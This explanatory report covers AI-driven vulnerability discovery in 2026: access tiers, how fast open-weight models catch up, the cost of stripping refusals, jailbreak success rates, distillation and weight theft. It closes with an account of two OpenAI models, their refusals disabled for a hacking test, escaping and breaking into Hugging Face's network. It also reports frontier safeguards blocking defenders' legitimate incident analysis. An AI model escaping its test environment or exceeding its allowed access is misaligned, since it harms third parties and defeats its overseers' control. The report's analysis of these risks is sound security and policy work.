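The flaws are mostly real, though often less serious than Claude rated them. Outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's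 dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws at the time, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Either count is small compared with the number of flaws Anthropic had found.

Companies searching their own code have patched flaws faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and an exchange of reports. On this evidence, people who can change the code themselves may get more flaws fixed with a weaker model than people with a stronger model who have to wait for someone else to make the repairs.

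### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it began expanding the program to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer legitimate security requests than the standard model (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

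The company now runs the program under the name Daybreak, which also covers its security tools. In August it divided vetted access into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. By late November the tiers worked like this:

| Tier | Who can apply | Newest general models | Specialized security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | None |
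| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

The Blue tier still reduces refusals on several earlier models, including GPT-6 Sol, but makes no difference on the newest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. In August, OpenAI said approved individuals could use either tier. Its current rules do not let individuals apply for Red, although a few have access as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore pass OpenAI's vetting and still face the same safeguards as the public on its best models.

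OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the most restricted model on November 5, initially for a select group of Red customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and produced working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research setup. OpenAI rated the model's risk "Critical", up from "High" for its previous security model. In attackers' hands, a model this good at writing exploits would be especially dangerous to machines that haven't received published fixes.

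GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity, and Mozilla soon began to release fixes. About half a year earlier, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in the same browser. Some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote in between, but one thorough search with a frontier model evidently left many flaws unfound. Defenders who lose access to each new generation of models could therefore fall behind again.

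The two companies' findings partly overlap. In June The Hacker News (2026) listed flaws that OpenAI's program helped uncover, including six in dnsmasq, a small networking program. At least two of them also appear on Anthropic's list. An attacker with a comparable model could plausibly have found them too, so fixing them was worthwhile. The overlap also means two sets of researchers spent time on the same flaws while thousands of other flaws waited for review.

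### Promote, manage or deny

The idea behind these programs predates both. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called it "differential access", which means shaping who can use powerful AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. Its report, *Asymmetry by Design*, describes three approaches.

Under "promote access," a developer spreads a low-risk capability as widely as it can, for example by publishing the model's weights or subsidizing its use. Under "manage access," it gives users different permissions based on how much it trusts them and what they need. "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would let a criminal gang attack like a well-funded state. Only a few defenders get access, under strict security. The report recommends measuring a model's ability in each area of hacking and basing the access decision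 on its highest score, so a developer would still be cautious with a model that is excellent at one task but mediocre at most others.

The report ranks defenders by criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much damage a successful attack on them would cause. Maturity is how well they can protect the model and use it. Organizations that score high on both, such as the makers of major operating systems and cloud services, are "keystone defenders." They share first priority with critical organizations of low maturity, such as many energy companies. Second priority goes to security researchers and others who are less critical but skilled enough to help many people.

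Glasswing's launch was close to deny by default, and its partners were mostly keystone defenders. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out that the 2025 report had proposed a "rapid response force" of such organizations, naming Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples. OpenAI's tiers and the split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are both forms of managed access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, with one set of safeguards for the public and another for approved users.

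Neither company has found an easy way to serve critical organizations with limited cybersecurity capabilities. A water utility should be among the first to get access because of the harm an attack could do, but it may fail the security checks or have nobody who can use the model. The 2025 report suggests extra support for such organizations and describes a service in which the model's operator attacks a client's systems and reports the weaknesses, so that the client never handles the model. Anthropic's plan to put Mythos 5 inside existing security products takes a similar approach. It should reach more utilities than direct access would, although each utility would still have to act on the results.

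### Who has to wait

Choosing partners by how many people depend on them favors large firms almost by definition. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the first Glasswing group as heavily weighted toward large US companies. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects those companies rely on lack the budget for them. The selection also has a commercial side, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and all three offered Mythos Preview to other participants through their cloud services.

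Still, a sensible list could hardly leave those companies out. A flaw in Windows or a major cloud service exposes far more people than one in a local clinic's booking system, and large firms have engineers who can start repairs at once. If the lead will last only a few months, starting with them probably prevents more harm than a lottery or a queue would. This reasoning justifies the order in which organizations get access, but not leaving the later ones without help until the lead is over.

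Small open-source projects may lack maintainers' time more than access to the model. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 projects on its own initiative, so many maintainers received findings from Mythos Preview without using it. Several told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The new $35 million fund provides credits, which can't pay volunteers for their time, so it helps only to the extent that Claude can take over the checking and repair. The $4 million Anthropic donated in cash is more flexible but much smaller. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends that Congress fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. O’Shei is right that maintainers are exposed, but admitting them to Daybreak Red would not give them more time.

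Trailing-edge organizations such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities face a similar problem. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that security vendors have little reason to build products for such a small and fragmented market. They want governments to pay for suitable tools and for engineers to work inside these organizations. They say managed access gives defenders time but doesn't include a plan for using it. The Glasswing figures support this for open-source software, where flaws were soon being found faster than they were fixed.

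Poorer countries may wait longer still. Anthropic's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and the company says it wants to go much further, but most countries have no partner. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, OpenAI has proposed extending its program over time to "allied democratic partners," which would leave out countries that are neither allies nor democracies. But people in countries without access use much of the same software as everyone else. Anthropic's list of disclosed flaws includes a serious one in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many low-income countries use to manage their data. The ministries didn't need an account with Anthropic for that flaw to be found.

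Another complaint is that private companies decide who counts as a defender. Buterin's worry about relying on "the good guys" applies here, because a developer can turn away a competitor, a critic or a researcher in a country it excludes. Outsiders also have trouble judging these decisions, since restricted models are harder for them to test. OpenAI partly addresses this by publishing its criteria and letting anyone over 18 apply for Blue. But one criterion is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which leaves the company wide discretion.

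Governments could make some of these choices instead. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers lack the classified intelligence needed to see the whole threat, so the US government should identify priority defenders and negotiate access for them. This would add better information and some public accountability. It would not satisfy Buterin, and it would do little for foreign defenders whom the US government has no interest in helping.

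The best reply to all these complaints is that a fix in shared software protects people who never had the model. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, and anyone whose device gets the update is protected for free, in any country. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, who want much broader programs, agree that the existing ones help defenders in general because the partners' systems are so widely used.

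The benefit reaches only those who install the fix, which trailing-edge organizations do slowly. It is also limited to widely used software. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give the example of programs that the US government develops for itself, which Glasswing does not cover and only the government can repair. The same is true of a hospital's custom scheduling system or a small bank's payment software. Nobody else is likely to search that code for the owner, so the owner needs access to a capable model, directly or through a product such as Claude Security. Unequal access does the most damage for such software, because an attacker who obtains a comparable model may be the first to search the code.

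## How soon open-weight models catch up

An attacker who can't pass a developer's vetting can wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore limits how long programs such as Glasswing can reserve an ability mainly for defenders. Most estimates from 2026 put this lag at four to seven months in cybersecurity, but it seems to be shorter for finding flaws than for carrying out long attacks.

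### Matching new open models to old closed ones

To measure the lag, researchers give an open model and several closed ones the same tasks. They find the closed model whose score is closest to the open model's and count the months between the two release dates. For example, an open model released in June that does as well as a closed model released that February is four months behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public analysis of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

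Part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suited a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 called for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

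AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and had never been among the best closed models for hacking.

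AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, the testers also can't tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has trouble sustaining a long plan. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured.

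AISI warned that its result may not predict later gaps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The open models in the study had caught up with closed models from before those jumps, and it was still unknown whether open developers could reproduce the jumps as quickly.

### Why the estimates differ

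*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, reports a similar result. CAISI combined scores from several benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

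The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag for a newer model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking ability. In May, Epoch had estimated that the average lag in general ability was four months. Epoch's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite.

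These estimates give similar lags, but they conflict more than that suggests. AISI and CAISI both put GLM-5.2 level with a leading closed model from February 2026. If Epoch counts its six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 would be level with closed models from January or February, and so hardly better than GLM-5.2. Yet testers who compared the two directly found a large improvement.

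Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Open models have been strongest at finding flaws. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at this in their tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026). But on ExploitBench, where models have to write exploits, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

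Many evaluators use ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model receives a faulty version of V8 along with the fix. It earns a few points for crashing the program and the maximum of 16 for running code of the attacker's choice. Because the model can see the fix, the benchmark comes close to measuring s from the earlier illustration, the share of fixed flaws that attackers can exploit after reading the fix.

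The lag also depends on whether evaluators look at a model's best attempt or its average one. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one run out of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model to complete it and GPT-5.5 was the second. Judged by its best attempt, K3 was only about three months behind Mythos Preview.

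K3's average run looks much less impressive. It reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed the network in six of ten runs by May. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The joint test did not include Moonshot's later model, K3.1 Pro.

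The best attempt is the more relevant measure for an attacker who can retry without consequences, such as one studying a downloaded program at home. The average matters more for an intruder inside a guarded network, who may get only one chance.

A lag in months also doesn't show the size of the difference in ability. The measured lag shrank between 2025 and June 2026, but Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. When closed models improve quickly, an open model can be only four months behind and still be unable to do many things the newest closed model can.

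### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 but received longer and more varied training. Part of that training was practice at finding flaws.

Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security checks and strengthened the model's safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected partners access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced defensive tools, not just a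 few developers of closed models.

After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

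Two weeks is very little time to install fixes. With the values in the earlier illustration, it would be enough only if owners took less than a week on average. The partners' early access may still have helped Z.ai test its safeguards, but those safeguards are weak and can be removed. The delay probably did more to set a precedent than to protect computers.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai's own results showed the same difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws and confirm they are real, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours, about half as many as Mythos 5.

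Anthropic published its own tests on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before malicious actors had similarly capable models, and that "those models have now arrived." Vonk (2026) gives the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second benchmark, with 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 did not do so in any task.

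These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the 410 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models would run from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favor to 6 points in Mythos Preview's. The attempts all concern the same 41 flaws, so the interval should be wider.

In a more realistic test, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is only one case, but GLM-5.3 could not have relied on published accounts of those bugs.

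Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and evidence that open models are dangerous supports its policy of restricting access. But a closed developer has little commercial reason to announce that a free model is almost as good as one it had kept from the public. Government tests also support Anthropic's main finding. On September 17, before Anthropic's report, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

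When Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The testers read the records and found that the model had never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the software around the model handled its earlier reasoning, and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37.

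The Japanese institute's score for GLM-5.3 is close to Z.ai's own result of about 8.7 points. CAISI obtained about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the institute allowed only one. In the institute's tests, GLM-5.3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, which averaged 5.22. That comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's lead, because the institute used revised settings only for the two GLM models.

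The institute pointed out two limits of the benchmark. It runs V8 on its own, without the further barriers a real browser has to keep an intruder away from the rest of the computer. The flaws are also public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them, or even exploits.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found signs of memorization in a separate test, in which it inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). In some of those runs, the model had already found the flaw and the remembered code only confirmed it. Irregular saw closed models use remembered code too, so memorization may inflate the scores of both open and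 closed models without changing the lag between them much. Remembered open-source code can also help an attacker, though less when the target is a company's private software.

Long attacks remain harder for open-weight models. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model completed three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between machines, found new routes through the networks and repaired its own tools. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 completed no attacks in the same suite, although it often got through the early stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

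Matching each result to the closest closed model gives GLM-5.3 a different lag for each kind of work:

| Kind of work | Nearest closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Under 3 months |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| Epoch's index of hacking ability | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
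| Attacks with several stages (Irregular) | GPT-5.2, December 2025, or later | Up to 8 months |

The last row is the least certain because Irregular did not match GLM-5.3 to a particular closed model. It had seen similar progress in closed models "beginning with GPT-5.2" and continuing through 2026. The pattern also appears in AISI's results for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks.

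Defenders have the shortest lead where attackers can study code privately and use whatever they find. Their lead is longer for attacks that a model runs from beginning to end, but skilled criminals don't need a model for every stage. They can have GLM-5.3 write the exploit and then do the rest themselves.

### What release dates leave out

Developers and their partners have a model before its public release date. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that by the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists Z.ai's partners in these trials, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The flaws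 were in programs including Android, Windows, macOS and widely used messaging apps.

These trials show that several organizations had the ability before the weights were public. The trials were defensive work, and nothing suggests that the partners misused the results, but if one of the organizations had wanted to attack, the defenders' lead over it would have been shorter than the open-weight lag. However, closed developers can search code with a new model before they announce it, which lengthens the defenders' lead.

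A company can sometimes reach a new level of ability without a better model. In June 2026 the Chinese security firm 360 said that its Tulongfeng system had matched Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. Evaluators who test a model with standard software will miss these gains. Anthropic mentions another example from ExploitBench, in which a model could run code of its choice for two flaws only when its testers added their own private software.

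Most attackers, however, also need time after the release before they can use a model effectively. They have to find enough computing power, connect the model to tools for testing programs, and learn which instructions and settings produce good results. A professional team at the Japanese institute got almost nothing out of GLM-5.3 on its first attempt, and the model's score rose almost fourteenfold after the team corrected the settings. An attacker who made the same mistake might conclude that the model was useless.

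This obstacle probably won't last long. The institute only had to read its records and change three settings, and others can copy a method that works. By late October, Ament, Edelman and Barry had already used GLM-5.3 against recent versions of Firefox (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). 日本時事新聞 also cites reports of attackers running open-weight models on cloud computers they had taken over. The delay is more likely to be weeks than months for a skilled group, but may be longer for a criminal who has never run a large model.

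### A lead that runs out and starts again

Mythos Preview reached its first partners on April 7, and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out around the end of August. Defenders therefore had a lead of about 145 days in writing exploits over people who rely on open models. With the values in the earlier illustration and a mean roll-out time of 60 days, a fix has to be published about 125 days before attackers catch up. Only fixes published in roughly the first three weeks would have been early enough. Few open-source fixes can have come out that soon, given how little maintainers had repaired by May. The 125-day figure depends on the illustration's invented values, though, so its exact size means little.

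By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, though, defenders with vetted access had moved on to Mythos 5, which was much better at writing exploits. Each new closed model can start another lead, and the size of that lead depends on how much better the model is. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic had its models write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

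Z.ai then reproduced much of that jump in less than five months, at least on tests of exploit writing, mainly by training an existing base model further. This partly answers the question AISI left open in July and suggests that a large improvement in a closed model does not guarantee defenders a longer lead. But Epoch found a longer lag, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up on the skills Z.ai trained most heavily while remaining further behind on others.

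Attackers keep GLM-5.3 permanently and, even after Mythos 5 gives defenders a new lead, can use it on every flaw that defenders found with Mythos Preview but never repaired. Mythos 5 helps defenders find flaws that the older model missed, as GPT-6 Cyber later did in Firefox, but those flaws also add to the repairs they need to make. A recurring lead is most useful to an organization that finishes its repairs before the next open model appears. For a trailing-edge organization that is still installing last year's fixes, each cycle mostly brings better-equipped attackers.

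Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own systems and those of private companies. Desktop computers may not be able to run such models for some time, since CAISI used data-center chips to run even GLM-5.2, but attackers can rent or steal computing power. The measured lags support the advice to prepare, but a five-month delay still helps a company that patches quickly.

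## Modified, copied and stolen models

The open-weight lag shows how long attackers must wait if they use open models as released and can't access closed ones. Some attackers can do better by changing an open model so that it stops refusing, training a model on a closed model's answers, or stealing a closed model's weights or someone else's access to it. Defenders may get less from a closed model than its test scores suggest, because its safeguards can block legitimate security work.

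### Open models that no longer refuse

Developers train a model to refuse some requests. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove it. Removing it gives an attacker full use of the model's existing hacking ability but doesn't improve that ability.

Vonk reports that Anthropic's researchers made this change to GLM-5.3 with about 2,200 hours of GPU time, which cost roughly $4,400, and estimated that an experienced team would spend about $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the modified one refused 2 to 12%. The modified model did as well as the original on science questions, which suggests the change did little general damage, but those questions don't test hacking ability. Most attackers don't need to spend even $1,200, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

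Fasano and colleagues tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards, with 50 trials of each in a simulated setting. The model complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of trials. Because there were so few trials, the true value of the lowest rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but two of the three require a kind of control that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so only the method with the 64% rate allowed a like-for-like comparison.

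Some attackers may not need to bypass a model's safeguards. When CAISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 requests that had a clearly malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that lacked one. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so the safeguards had some effect on people who rely on prompts alone. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models.

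The developer cannot reverse any of this. A website can delete modified copies, but people who have already downloaded them keep them. Demand is large. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face labeled "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of these models are probably too weak for serious hacking, and people also want unrestricted models for reasons other than hacking.

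A modified GLM-5.3 still can't do what the original couldn't, and the original was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. The further offensive training that Saxe warns about could add new abilities. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 in much this way to produce GLM-5.3, but it had the resources of a company with $105 million in revenue in 2025. An intelligence agency could attempt something similar, but most criminal groups would have to wait for someone else to do it.

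Attackers also need the hardware to run the model and the skill to use it. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in real use weren't very good. He thought attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. He said this before GLM-5.3 came out, but removing a model's refusals doesn't help a user who can't judge its answers.

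Privacy may matter as much to attackers as the lack of refusals. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private model that helps with many tasks could change it greatly. He imagines people managing teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. If the agents ran on a closed model, its developer would have a chance to notice the operation at each stage.

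### Training on a closed model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do it without permission by sending a closed model a very large number of questions and training on the replies. The imitation may have much of the original's skill, but the original developer's controls don't apply to it. If the competitor then publishes the weights, attackers get that skill sooner than they otherwise would.

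Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It alleges that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so checking accounts one at a time might not reveal the pattern.

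AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of the alleged exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the alleged total. The exchanges targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Hacking draws on all of these, but it was not a listed target.

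These are Anthropic's allegations about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic is well placed to count exchanges because it can see who used its service and how much. It is less able to tell what another company did with the answers, and the counts don't show how much any model improved as a result.

The claim about Z.ai is weaker. Z.ai was not one of the three companies Anthropic accused in February. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 "may be" an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Similar performance alone can't show whether GLM-5.2 was distilled, since two developers can reach the same level by training on similar tasks.

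Distillation can copy only what appears in the closed model's replies. If safeguards block requests for exploits, the replies will contain few exploits to learn from. The strongest security models are also harder to distill because few people can use them, and millions of exchanges from a vetted hospital or bank would stand out. GLM-5.3 is therefore unlikely to have gained its skill at writing exploits through mass copying of Mythos Preview. Z.ai could still have distilled general coding skills from publicly available models and trained the hacking skills itself.

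Distillation also costs much more than removing refusals. The distiller has to pay for the answers, keep replacing accounts that the developer closes, and already have a capable model to train. This takes the resources of an AI company or a government, so criminals benefit only if someone publishes or leaks the resulting model.

Closing accounts stops further copying, but the distiller keeps what it has already collected. A developer that detects the copying after 16 million exchanges may be able to protect its next model, but it can't remove what the competitor's model has already learned from the previous one.

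### Stolen accounts and stolen weights

According to Axios, criminals already buy access to closed models through stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paying customer's account. The buyer gets a better model than any open one, at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. The safeguards on the customer's account usually still apply, and the developer can cancel the key as soon as it or the customer notices the theft.

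A vetted defender's account would be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because the model refuses fewer requests from it, so OpenAI's requirements for hardware keys and approved IP addresses matter. They don't help if the thief works for the approved company or has taken over one of its computers, so the security of vetted access partly depends on the security of every organization that has it. Admitting more small clinics and utilities would help them defend themselves but also give attackers more accounts to target.

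Stolen weights would be far more damaging because the thief could run the model privately, remove its refusals and share it, and the developer could do nothing about the copies. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved defenders use their security models without handing over the weights, so someone who breaks into an ordinary customer's systems should gain access only to that customer's account.

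Stealing frontier weights has no established price. An attacker would have to break into a well-defended company or recruit someone inside it, then copy a very large amount of data unnoticed. However, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig discovered ransomware that specifically targets trained AI models on corporate networks. Its operators want a ransom for models that are expensive to replace, but someone who can lock a company out of its weights may also be able to copy them.

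A thief would still need data-center chips to run a stolen model, and would not have the developer's own tools or later versions. Like an open model, a stolen one would lose its advantage as defenders got newer models, except against machines that nobody updates. For those machines, a theft on the day a model is finished would eliminate the defenders' lead, however long the open-weight lag is.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

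In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent system had broken into part of its network. The system got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

The staff first used frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. They ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

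Many people saw the case as proof that safeguards favor attackers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should face no limits on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that responders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an incident. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his complaint fairly describes what happened to his staff. But Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

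At that point nobody at Hugging Face knew which model the attacker had used. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the American technology services company WWT, reports that OpenAI disclosed the answer on July 21. The attack came from two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which had escaped from an internal hacking test. OpenAI had switched off their usual refusals for the test.

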